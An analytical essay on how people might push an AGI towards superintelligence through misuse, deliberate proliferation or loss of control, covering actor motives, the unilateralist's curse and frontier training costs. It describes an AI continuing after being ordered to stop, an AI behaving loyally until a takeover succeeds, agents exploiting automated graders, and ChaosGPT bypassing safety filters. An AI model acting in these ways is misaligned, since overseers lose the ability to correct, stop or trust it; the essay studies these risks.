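# Human-driven paths from AGI to superintelligence: misuse, deliberate proliferation and loss of control

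## What AGI, ASI and proto-ASI are, and where people enter the path

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI more capable than large organisations of humans across most cognitive tasks. Nobody has built ASI, and whether anyone has built AGI is in dispute. Critch and Russell noted in *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale AI risks, that most research on how AI could cause a catastrophe has concerned a single advanced system with the wrong goals. In a different family of scenarios, terrorists, nihilists, authoritarian states, wealthy individuals or disloyal employees get hold of a human-level AI, push it towards superintelligence, and lose control of it or deliberately give control up. How plausible that is depends partly on the technology and partly on who these people are and what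 they can do.

### The terms

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), places AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. A single such system could do the desk work of an accountant or a paralegal about as well as an ordinary worker in either job. Current models already beat humans at many things, and the first AGI would presumably keep those strengths.

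Their bar for ASI is much higher. The system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. For example, an ASI would do a decade's work of an entire research field in about a year. The experts have only 2010 technology, so they cannot win by building an ASI first. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structure, does not qualify because it is superhuman at only that one task.

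That leaves a wide gap, which Genewein and colleagues acknowledge but do not subdivide. The gap probably matters more than either end for judging what a determined outsider could do. A proto-ASI is a system that is past human level in important fields and able to help improve itself, but is not yet an ASI. For example, it might write better software and design better machine-learning experiments than nearly any human, yet be unable to replace a large company. None of these labels marks a sharp line. Genewein and colleagues rely on the Legg-Hutter score, which treats intelligence as a continuum. It is a theoretical measure that averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could in principle pose, with more weight on the simpler ones. Real systems are also uneven, so a model could qualify as a proto-ASI through its programming and research while lacking the breadth of an AGI.

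In these scenarios, a model's weights change hands. The weights are numbers, and training makes a model by adjusting them until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model. Anthropic trained Claude Fable 5.2 before releasing it on 9 November 2026. When a customer asks it to repair a program, producing the answer is inference, for which Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $40 per million output tokens, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

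Whoever has a model's weights can run and alter it. Anthropic does not release the weights of Fable 5.2, so its customers can only send requests. Baidu published the weights of a new model the same month, PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A model whose weights anyone may download is called an open-weight model. The holder of a system is the person, group or state that has a running copy and can decide what it does. Anthropic is therefore a holder of Fable 5.2, while its customers are not, and anyone who runs Baidu's model on their own machines is a holder of that model.

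For an AI that can do research, compute (the computing power used for training or inference) works much like staff. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the chip industry now needs about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep up its old rate of progress. Someone with such an AI and enough chips could run 20 times as many copies of it within hours by moving chips from other work. Each copy is exact and includes what the system has learned since it started running, so anyone else who obtains one starts from the point the first holder has reached.

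### Four routes, and who would run them

Genewein and colleagues set out four technical routes from AGI to ASI, which can run side by side and feed one another.

Scaling means continuing to use larger models, more data and more compute, which has worked so far. Performance has roughly followed power laws, so each further proportional gain requires multiplying the compute, and costs rise steeply. Effective compute, which combines spending, better chips and more efficient algorithms, grows roughly tenfold a year according to the report's figures. Only a large company or a state can sustain that growth for long, and it needs investors, suppliers and staff.

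Companies now train large neural networks mostly on human-made data. A new paradigm would replace this method, perhaps with a different architecture or hardware modelled on neurons. Genewein and colleagues consider such shifts almost impossible to predict. Many more groups could also bring one about, because a small group with one very good idea might need far less compute than its rivals. If it published the idea, everyone else would need less as well. But people may recognise a new paradigm only after somebody has tried it at scale, which would give the advantage back to well-funded groups.

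The third route keeps each AI at human level and adds more of them. Thousands or millions of AGI copies divide up a problem as a company would, except that an AGI chief executive could in some literal sense talk to every employee. Genewein and colleagues quote a rough estimate that the AI population could grow about 25-fold a year, which would turn a thousand copies into 625,000 in two years. No one knows whether near-identical copies gain as much from teamwork as humans do, since human groups draw much of their strength from having different people in them. Possession matters most on this route, because anyone with a working AGI and the compute for inference has the main ingredients without inventing anything.

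The claim that somebody runs the system is also least true of this route, because a collective could grow out of a market in AI services with no one directing the whole. People would still own the machines and put the agents to work, but none of them would have decided to build an ASI, and deterring any one of them would achieve little.

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. They can write better code and designs for their successors. They can also produce better training data, as AlphaZero did when it learned superhuman chess and Go from its own games, with each round of search producing data to train the next. Groups of AIs might also specialise and reinvest the resources this frees. Genewein and colleagues think the loop could accelerate uncontrollably, fade out or do anything in between, and there is no past case on which to base a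 forecast. Experiments and chip-making still take time and money, which presumably limits poorly funded holders of these systems most.

Someone also has to choose how to test whether a new version is better. Good tests for general superhuman ability do not exist yet, and groups of agents have already exploited the blind spots of automated graders. A careful holder might stop once the tests were no longer informative, but one who feared being overtaken would have a reason to continue.

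Genewein and colleagues deliberately leave out the operator. They discuss only technology and assume that researchers will solve alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend) well enough, though they warn that this is a substantial assumption. It also leaves open what solving alignment means. If it means that an AI reliably does what its holder wants, the AI would help a holder who wants to kill everyone. If it means that the AI refuses such a holder, it has to keep refusing even when the holder can alter its weights.

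How much the operator matters depends on whether superhuman AI can be kept aligned. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, 2025) argues that superhuman AI would kill us all, whoever made it. If that is right, more holders would mainly make this happen sooner. The Windows on Theory essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026) is more hopeful. It holds that keeping AI aligned as it grows more capable is possible, and that this depends on execution and investment rather than new discoveries. On that view the operator matters a great deal, because many of the people in these scenarios would neither take care nor invest in safety research. The disagreement is unresolved, but an assessor who gives the hopeful view even moderate weight should want to know who is running the system.

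### Misuse, deliberate proliferation and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a human intends and uses an AI to bring about. Loss of control is a state in which whoever holds the system can no longer correct, limit or shut it down. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* makes a similar distinction but defines misuse more broadly, attributing misuse risks to human decisions and accident risks to an AI that acts against its operators. Deliberate proliferation means knowingly publishing, giving away, selling or leaking a system or the means to build one. The person who does it may not intend any harm.

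Misuse, deliberate proliferation and loss of control can all occur on one path. Suppose an engineer at an AI company comes to believe that no company should own an AGI, and gives a copy to a rich acquaintance who claims to agree. This is deliberate proliferation, done with good intentions. The acquaintance then uses the system to ruin a business rival with forged documents, which is misuse. The rival gets his own AI and fights back, so the acquaintance has his copies develop successively stronger versions. He stops checking the results closely because checking takes time. Eventually he orders the system to stop and it continues, which is loss of control.

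An analyst who studied only the last step would see an alignment failure and recommend better training methods, but the man had no interest in them. Martin's analysis would cover the fraud but not the last step, because it excludes catastrophes in which the AI clearly defies its operators.

Researchers have the same trouble classifying mixed cases. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published descriptions of AI risks, records who or what causes each harm and whether it is intentional. Entries on misuse consistently attribute the harm to humans acting intentionally. Among entries on interactions between several AIs, no combination of cause and intent accounts for more than 32%. In the 2019 expert survey that Martin starts from, respondents gave a median 20% to "other", meaning none of the five scenarios offered. Windows on Theory treats misuse, loss of control and concentration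 of power as overlapping families of risk, and notes that remedies for one can worsen another. Restricting access to strong models makes misuse harder but also concentrates power in the few who keep access. The engineer in the example was acting on a crude version of the worry about concentrated power.

### Whose intention?

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts disasters that kill all or almost all humans by who or what, if anything, intended the killing. The five categories are unintentional disasters and those intended by a state, an institution, an individual or small group, or an AI. Each case goes into the first category that fits, so in principle the categories don't overlap.

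Critch and Tsimerman count mass death as intentional even if nobody meant to kill everyone. They borrow the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a murder that causes mass death as collateral damage makes the whole event murder. In their scenario for states, governments program fleets of drones to respond automatically when red lines are crossed. One violation triggers the next, and the war kills almost all of humanity. No government wanted that outcome, but it still counts as intentional because the drones' purpose was to kill some people.

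Their scenario for AI shows how much human conduct such a label can cover. A social-media AI seeking more abilities sends a robot with a bag of cash to an employee of an AGI company. The employee, tempted by the money and somewhat afraid of the robot, hands over a copy of the AGI. The two systems take power and eventually exterminate humanity. Critch and Tsimerman classify this under AI, correctly by their rule, since no human set out to kill everyone. Yet the outcome depends on an act of proliferation by a person who had a motive and at least some chance to refuse.

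The engineer's case shifts between categories even more. If the runaway system kills everyone as a side effect of some other project, the omnicide is unintentional. If the system decides to kill, the case is assigned to AI. If the acquaintance had ordered it to murder his rival, transferred intent would make the acquaintance responsible for the disaster, at least where the other deaths followed from that order. The engineer, the gift and the training runs are identical in all three versions. The classification assigns primary responsibility well, but somebody trying to prevent the disaster would have had to intervene at the same points each time.

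### Where AI stands in late 2026

OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as the beginning of the "AGI era", in the words of International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026), though Genewein and colleagues still write of AGI as a future development in a revision dated 11 November. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad index of capabilities and three points behind on another, according to Zvi's *AI #195*, and neither company has released the weights. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is more telling evidence for a path to ASI. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October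 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The speed-up estimate is fragile, because it drops to 1.4 times when the calculation includes other companies' models, as Lorica noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), and because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarised METR's view as saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The leading systems thus already help to improve their successors, which is one of the defining features of a proto-ASI, but skilled people are still in charge of the work.

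### Six questions for an assessor

An assessor has to judge a path before anyone has followed it to the end. This is easier when the assessor treats the path as a chain of conditions, much as the risk analysts Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum do in their fault-tree model of ASI catastrophe. Sorting paths by intention helps little. The order of the conditions matters because how one is met narrows how the next can be met. For example, a state and a lone billionaire need different helpers.

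1. Who wants it? Somebody must want a system well beyond AGI, though they need not want the disaster.
2. How do they get it? They can build a system, steal one, or receive one from a person who chose to pass it on.
3. Can they improve it? Holding an AGI is of limited use for this purpose without the compute, data and skill to take it further.
4. Whose help do they need? Engineers, suppliers and financiers can all refuse or talk, and AI may replace some of them.
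5. How do they lose control? The holder may make a mistake, cut corners in a race, or let go deliberately.
6. Who could stop it? Companies, governments or other AI systems would have to notice in time and be able to act.

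## Who might build or release such a system, and what they would want from it

Nearly everyone with a reason to push an AGI towards superintelligence would want to use it for something, such as winning a war or leaving their company without competitors. Far fewer would want it to escape human control. In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) asked which people would cause an existential catastrophe if they had the means, and found surprisingly little discussion of the question. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) distinguishes terror, where someone causes a catastrophe intentionally, from error, where someone causes it by accident. Torres thinks that far more people might cause one by accident than on purpose.

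Some people might release an AI on purpose, while others might lose control of one they were trying to rule through. Someone who wants a release can skip safety work altogether. A would-be ruler needs the AI to obey, so he has a reason to do that work, but he endangers everyone if he rushes it or gets it wrong. Proof that nobody can control an ASI would put off a sensible dictator, but it might encourage a nihilist.

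*Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists eleven kinds of people and organisations that might want to create a malevolent AI. Militaries, governments, corporations and would-be world conquerors want dominance. Black-hat hackers want to steal or sabotage, and other criminals want a proxy to take the risk and the blame. Doomsday cults want the end of the world, some depressed people might try to commit suicide by AI, and psychopaths might want to be remembered in history. The list also includes people who ignore caution because they want to prove that AI is harmless, and unethical safety researchers who build something dangerous to justify their funding.

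Pistono and Yampolskiy admit that their list is far from comprehensive, and they do not estimate how many people fit each category. Although the list was compiled to identify malicious people, most of its entries describe people who would want the AI to follow instructions. Only the cultists, the suicidal and the psychopaths would plausibly be content for it to act outside human control.

### Terrorists with political aims

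Nationalist, separatist, Marxist and anarchist terrorists want to change who governs, or how. Torres considers them unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe on purpose, because their goals generally require civilisation and humanity to survive. Al-Qaeda, for example, wants the world to live under sharia law, which would be impossible if humanity died out. Suicide bombers, too, usually intend their deaths to help their group survive.

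Weaker tools are enough for these aims. A group that wants a government to withdraw its troops gains little from a machine that can outdo an entire research field. The first misuse that *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) discusses is help with biological weapons, which would not require an ASI.

A political group that obtained an ASI could use it to govern. The group would then resemble a small, poor and hunted state, anxious to keep control but short of the means to do so. As far as is publicly known, no such group has tried to develop its own advanced AI.

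### People who want everyone dead

An omnicidal actor wants to kill all or most of humanity. According to Torres, someone who deliberately causes complete extinction must want every other human to die and must not care about surviving. Torres later sorted dangerous people by four possible aims in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (2023): killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. Critch and Tsimerman imagine several motives in their fictional scenario about individuals. Some people want justice for past genocides, some want to end human suffering by ending humanity, some enjoy the feeling of power, and some want to give AI a fresh start without humanity's flaws.

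Whether a person would want an ASI depends on which of these aims they have. Killing a great many people doesn't require one, but someone who wants everyone dead might need it, because a plague would probably leave survivors and a hostile ASI could search for them. A radical environmentalist who wants humans gone so that nature can recover has a reason to avoid ASI, since an uncontrolled one might well use up the forests too. Torres imagines such a person choosing a pathogen that infects only humans.

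Torres also thinks that three known attackers would plausibly have pressed a doomsday button. The two students who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 built 99 explosive devices and hoped for something as spectacular as the Oklahoma City bombing. James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel in 2010, wanted people to stop having children. Perhaps all three would have pressed the button, but that takes only a second. Turning an AGI into an ASI would presumably take months or years of work, probably alongside other people, and they would have to keep wanting the result throughout. It would also take skill, and the Columbine attackers could not get their propane bombs to explode. The thought experiment is therefore mainly relevant to a future in which somebody else has already done most of the work.

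ChaosGPT is a well-known case of someone ordering an AI to kill everyone. In 2023, a month after the release of GPT-4, an open-source project got round the model's safety filters and turned it into an autonomous agent. It was told to "destroy humanity", "establish global dominance" and "attain immortality". According to Hendrycks and colleagues, ChaosGPT compiled research on nuclear weapons and sent tweets to try to influence people. It could not plan far ahead, hack computers or spread, so nothing came of it. The episode shows how quickly somebody will give such an order once it is possible. It is poor evidence that the same person would have given the order to a system able to carry it out, since it looks at least partly like a stunt and took almost no effort.

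The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the more serious precedent. It was wealthy, and its members included university-trained scientists. It tried to use biological weapons, apparently without killing anyone, and then turned to the nerve gas sarin, which five members released on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. Hendrycks and colleagues give 13 dead and 5,800 injured, while Torres gives 12 dead and up to 5,000 sickened. The attack came nowhere near starting the world war that the cult hoped to set off.

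Aum had the motive, the money and the scientists, yet it fell far short of its goal. That should lower estimates of what a rich cult could do with an AGI. The main reason for doubt is that an AGI might supply the competence Aum lacked. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI assistants to increase the number of people with the skills to make pathogens by orders of magnitude, and the number able to do AI research could grow in a similar way. But a cult that cannot tell good work from bad would also have trouble judging what its AI produces.

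Aum's members expected to survive Armageddon, so they did not strictly want extinction. Torres notes that no notable group has ever combined suicide with omnicide. Thirty-nine members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves in 1997 and left everyone else alone, while the groups that wanted to destroy the world expected to survive. This is reassuring about doomsday buttons but much less so about ASI, because a believer who is not suicidal could still release one in the mistaken belief that God will protect the faithful.

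### Successionists, and people who would set an AI free

Successionists think it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humans as the ruling intelligence. Their goal requires a system capable of ruling, and keeping it under human control would defeat that goal.

Some prominent people in technology have argued that humans should accept AIs surpassing or replacing them. Hendrycks and colleagues report that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, regards AIs as humanity's rightful heirs and has called it "speciesist" for humans to keep control of them. The AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued that humans will not remain "the crown of creation", and that this is fine because we are part of a grander development towards complexity. Richard Sutton, another leading AI scientist, thinks that AIs "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession".

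Hendrycks and colleagues call the broader desire to accelerate AI without restrictions alarmingly common among leading researchers and technology executives, but a few quotations can't show how common it is. Expecting humanity to be superseded is also very different from secretly releasing a system. Page, Schmidhuber and Sutton have pursued AI openly, through ordinary research and business.

Successionists want ASI to replace humanity as the dominant entity, and unlike most nihilists, some of them have talent, money and access. Their cause can also sound noble, which presumably helps them recruit. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio observes that some groups openly want this outcome. He points out that an operator who shared their ideology could explicitly give a system the goal of preserving itself.

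A thoughtful successionist, though, would at least care what kind of ASI replaced humanity. Someone who hopes for a universe of growing beauty and complexity would not want an ASI that turned it into paperclips. He would therefore have to find out what the system valued before releasing it, which is a large part of the alignment problem. A careless successionist might just assume that any system so intelligent deserves to replace us.

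Other people might release a system without wanting humans to be replaced. Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose limits on its spread, and many of them expect the results to be good. Hendrycks and colleagues also predict that people will form emotional bonds with AI companions, and that some will demand rights or autonomy for them. Someone who frees an AI out of pity will free the one they are fond of, even if it is far from being an ASI. It may become a proto-ASI or an ASI only later, when nobody can stop it.

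### Authoritarian states

An authoritarian government wants above all to stay in power, and AI well short of ASI can do a great deal to keep it there. Hendrycks and colleagues describe regimes that use AI to process surveillance of the whole population, so that a small group can rule without enlisting millions of officials. Such a regime might also survive the death of its dictator, which is when some past regimes have fallen.

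A government's reasons for going further come mostly from competition with other countries. An ASI might bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all opponents, and a government that believes this has to worry about who builds one first. Bengio expects that some will be strongly tempted to gain power through ASI, and that they will justify it by the fear that their adversaries will do it first. Democracies can reason in the same way. However, Bengio thinks totalitarian regimes are more likely to let a rogue ASI emerge unintentionally, because they lack good ways of correcting themselves. For instance, an engineer may put off telling a dictator that his new system is misbehaving.

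Torres argues that states are unlikely to cause extinction intentionally because they are generally not suicidal. But states have accepted some alarming risks. Hendrycks and colleagues count 15 countries that developed biological weapons in the twentieth century, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, even though a contagious disease can spread back to the country that released it. Torres gives the example of a rogue state that plans to win by nuclear attack and has to work out how many missiles would subdue the world's governments without causing a nuclear winter. It might miscalculate. A state that takes an ASI project a step beyond what its engineers can vouch for runs the same kind of risk.

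### Wealthy individuals, companies and AI-enabled coups

Anyone who wanted to seize a country used to need a great many helpers. Soldiers had to obey, officials had to turn up for work, and workers had to keep the economy going. If enough of them refused, the plot failed. Tom Davidson, a researcher whom Wiblin (2025) interviewed in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, thinks that advanced AI could remove this dependence on human participation. He identifies three threats:

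- In a military coup, plotters subvert armed forces that already exist and that have come to rely on AI.
- With self-built hard power, a private group develops AI-controlled armed forces of its own.
- In autocratisation, an elected leader uses AI to dismantle the checks and balances on his office.

Davidson also worries about secret loyalties. Someone at an AI developer could train a system to covertly serve a particular person or group, and an army or ministry might then adopt it without knowing this.

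A billionaire is best placed to raise his own forces, while the head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that other people rely on. Neither strictly needs an ASI to stage a coup, only enough dependable AI to replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part. But a government under attack will have AI too, so the plotter has reason to want better AI, and a plan for a coup can turn into an ASI project.

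The plotter wants complete control, but his plan removes most of the means of keeping it. Once AIs have replaced his human subordinates, few people are left who could check the AIs, and he can't bring in outside auditors without revealing the plot. If an AI conquers a country and then hands it to him, that is good evidence that alignment worked, but it comes only after the takeover. Before then, he can learn very little from the AI's good behaviour, because an AI with aims of its own could help just as loyally until the takeover succeeded.

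Nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled coup. Hendrycks and colleagues describe corporations pursuing power through long efforts to weaken the laws that restrict them, which is less extreme than raising a private army. But ordinary coups have been common in history, so AI-enabled coups haven't been held back by a shortage of people willing to seize power.

Some rich people would want an ASI for reasons other than ruling. One might have a fatal illness that only a great leap in medicine could cure. With perhaps a year to live, he might accept a risk to everyone that he would have rejected when he was healthy. Unlike the plotter, he may need something close to an ASI. He would want to keep control of it, but he would not have time to be careful.

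### Criminals and spies so far

The documented misuse of AI is more mundane. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its Claude models to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November 2025 it reported an espionage campaign against about thirty targets by a group it believed had Chinese state sponsorship. The group used Claude for most of the work and got into a small number of the targets.

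These users wanted money and secrets, and they wanted the AI to obey them. In neither case did they try to build a stronger system or set one free. But a developer's threat report covers only misuse the developer noticed on its own service. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines would not appear in it, and would be much closer to the kind of holder this section is about.

### How the number of holders changes the odds

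Even if few people would release such a system, it takes only one. Suppose that each of n holders independently has a probability p of releasing it. All of them refrain with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, the chance is 9.6% with ten holders, 63% with a hundred, and more than 99.99% with a thousand.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, reach this formula without assuming that anyone is malicious or even selfish. In their model, several people could each take some action that affects everybody, and each wants to take it only if it would do good overall. Each person estimates the action's true value, V*, with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If F is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, one person will wrongly approve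 of a harmful action with probability p = 1 − F(−V*).

If the errors in people's estimates follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the action's true value, V*, is −1 (clearly harmful), each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. With only four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Even if the group judges well on average, its most optimistic member determines whether the action is taken.

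Their clearest historical example is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done this in the mid-nineteenth century, and in 1859 a landowner called Thomas Austin did. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

Well-meaning people can avoid the curse if they recognise the situation they are in. One option is to require a stronger case before acting alone. In a version of the model where the true value is also normally distributed around zero, each of two people should act only if their own estimate exceeds 0.54, and with four people the threshold rises to 1. Another option is to defer to a group decision, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they suspended recombinant DNA research until a conference could agree on guidelines. The formula also covers a nihilist, but neither option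 would affect him. He has not misjudged the common good, so better information won't change his mind.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, objects that people who act alone are already discouraged by everything from social pressure to prison, and that humanity owes a great deal to those who went ahead anyway. Bostrom and colleagues largely accept the historical point. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War and would presumably have kept quiet if he had deferred to his colleagues.

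The essay makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, but treats altruists acting alone as a minor factor there because people widely understand the harm. That seems right for nerve gas but is less convincing for AGI, because intelligent people still disagree about whether spreading it would do any harm, and this kind of disagreement produces the unilateralist's curse.

The assumption that holders decide independently is much less plausible. They read the same news and may run copies of the same model. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a uranium chain reaction could cause an enormous explosion, and vowed to tell no one. When war broke out he changed his mind, because the Germans were probably working on a bomb. Bostrom and colleagues use him as a possible case of the unilateralist's curse, but the war also gave any other physicist keeping the same secret the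 same new reason to talk, so one event could change many decisions at once. A race for ASI could affect holders in a similar way, while a disaster after the first release might frighten all the others into stopping.

The value of p is also uncertain, and this undermines the figure for a thousand holders more than anything else. An assessor might think it 90% likely that no holder would ever release a system, and 10% likely that each holder has a one-in-ten chance of doing so. The average value of p is still 1%, but the chance of a release is now 6.5% with ten holders and never exceeds 10%, however many there are. A release is no longer nearly certain with a thousand holders, because most of the assessor's doubt is about what holders in general are like, and adding more of them doesn't reduce that doubt.

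However, p probably rises as a technology spreads. The first holders are likely to be large organisations with a lot to lose. Later holders will include people whom those organisations would never have trusted with a copy.

### How rare are people who are both willing and able?

A sceptic would say that 1% is far too high for deliberate mass killing. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that sociopaths and psychopaths make up around 3% of the population, which would be roughly 240 million people. Hardly any of them ever attempt a massacre. The same paper cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and as far as anyone knows, none of them has deliberately started a pandemic.

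We can use that to estimate a rough upper limit on the risk. Suppose 30,000 people have had this ability for ten years, which makes 300,000 person-years without a case. As a statistical rule of thumb, if something has not happened in N trials, its rate is probably below 3/N. The chance that one such person tries and succeeds in a given year is then probably below 1 in 100,000. If AGI holders were no more likely to do this, a thousand of them would together have at most about a 1% chance a year of causing a deliberate catastrophe, or a little under 10% over a decade.

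I would not rely too heavily on these numbers. Fewer people had the skills ten years ago, so the true upper bound is somewhat higher. More importantly, trained biologists have careers, colleagues and employers who vetted them, and a cult that made an effort to acquire an AGI would be a much less reassuring sample.

Torres agrees with the sceptic that fewer types of people would want an existential catastrophe than one might suspect, but expects the danger to grow because climate change and species loss will strain societies, and apocalyptic movements tend to arise under strain. Environmental damage could also push some activists towards violence. An increase is plausible, but Torres does not estimate its size, and even a tenfold rise in a very small number may leave it small.

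The pathogen record is evidence about people who want mass death, but we can learn almost nothing from it about someone who frees an AI out of pity or gives it away in the belief that everyone should have one. It also doesn't cover a government or a billionaire who wants to rule. Wanting to be more powerful than one's rivals is an ordinary motive, and a state that already keeps weapons it hopes never to use would have enough reason to build an ASI if it believed a rival was close to having one.

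## Building or stealing a frontier system

People with any of these motives still need a system. If nobody publishes one or passes them a copy, they can build or steal one. Building one takes very large amounts of money, chips and electricity, and many experienced staff. Stealing one is much cheaper, but someone else has to have built it first, and the thief has to get past the owner's security.

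Each of these obstacles stops different actors. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, repeats a 2015 allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. That would pay for a large training run, but sanctions make it very hard for North Korea to buy the chips. A software billionaire can buy chips but has no intelligence service to steal a frontier system.

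### What a frontier training run takes

A frontier model is one that matches or beats the best models of its time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI spent $490 million on training Grok 4. The run took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 chip at about $2 an hour, which is a little over 100 days with 100,000 chips. It also took 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which Epoch AI says is roughly the energy a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. All of these figures are uncertain because xAI's public statements are vague.

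Renting the chips for the length of the training run would cost roughly $490 million, but someone starting from nothing would need far more. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, a study of which countries could have their own frontier AI, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate that a 100,000-chip cluster would cost $3 billion to $5 billion to buy, relying partly on a consultancy's figures. The cluster would also need 130 to 180 megawatts of power. The owner could use it again after the run, but would need the money to buy it up front.

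The cost of the final training run also leaves out the failures that came before it. OpenAI used about $5 billion of compute for research and development in 2024, according to Epoch AI, which relied partly on documents OpenAI had shown to investors. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4.5 took 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Even at the top of Epoch's ranges for chips, days and price, the run would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the total. Most of the rest presumably went on experiments, dead ends and models that OpenAI never released. A newcomer can avoid some dead ends by reading what others have published, but still has to find out which published methods work at scale.

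That depends largely on staff. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute a quarter to a half of development costs to researchers, and observe that money alone does not buy the know-how the leading laboratories have built up. Inexperience also adds to the expense, since a mistake that wastes one day of a run like Grok 4's costs nearly $5 million.

Keeping up with the frontier is harder than reaching it once, because the cost of training a frontier model keeps rising. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* covered 45 models and found that the cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year. Woodward and Rogoyski cite growth of 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and expect single runs to pass $1 billion by 2027. More recent growth may have been slower. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive known run in July 2026 cost roughly ten times as much as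 GPT-4's in 2023, which is about a doubling each year. Even at that rate, anyone with a fixed budget would soon be unable to afford a frontier run.

### Who could build one

The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, and the fifty top-ranked models all come from those two countries. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no other state is on a credible path to independent frontier capability. Other governments have plenty of money. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, and Saudi Arabia plans to spend over $100 billion, but both depend on American chips. The European Union wants four or five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 imported processors.

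One European gigafactory would have enough chips to repeat Grok 4's training run in three or four months. A rich state could therefore probably build something close to the frontier of 2025, but not independently, because it would need its suppliers' permission. The Emirates obtained chips by accepting American export conditions and limits on their cooperation with China. An authoritarian government on good terms with Washington or Beijing may therefore get what it needs, whereas a sanctioned one will struggle at any price. The barrier depends on how suppliers judge their customers, and those judgements could be wrong or could change.

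For a private actor, xAI is the best precedent. Musk founded it in 2023, when OpenAI and Google already had years of experience, and it released Grok 4 in July 2025. Mezha's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million* describes how xAI trained the model in Memphis on Colossus, a supercomputer with over 200,000 processors in a former Electrolux factory. Mobile gas turbines appear to have supplied most of the power. The supercomputer's successor, Colossus 2, has about 550,000 newer chips. So a determined founder with enough money was able to enter the field despite the established companies' head start, without government backing or his own chip factory.

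But hardly anyone could do what Musk did. He was already one of the richest people in the world, he ran other large engineering companies, and well-known researchers were willing to work for him. xAI also bought chips, hired staff and raised money openly. A billionaire building ASI in secret would have to give up most of the advantages that made xAI fast. xAI's history is much better evidence about a founder whose project looks legitimate, and who could build the system lawfully and in public. The danger would come from what he later decided to do with it.

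Terrorists and cults cannot currently build a frontier system. Aum Shinrikyo was rich for a cult, but it would have needed billions of dollars and Nvidia's cooperation to build one.

### How fast the barrier falls

Today's frontier systems will be cheaper to reproduce later, because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less compute and chips keep improving. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

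The range makes an enormous difference. If the requirement falls r-fold each year, a drop by a factor of F takes ln F / ln r years. A thousandfold drop therefore takes:

- 6.3 years at 3 times a year
- 3.9 years at 6 times a year
- 1.7 years at 60 times a year.

If the training run for the first AGI costs $5 billion, a thousandfold drop would bring the cost down to $5 million, which many thousands of companies, criminal groups and individuals could afford. The drop would take six years under the low estimate. Under the high estimate, it would take less than two years, which is barely enough time to pass a law. Better chips would shorten these periods.

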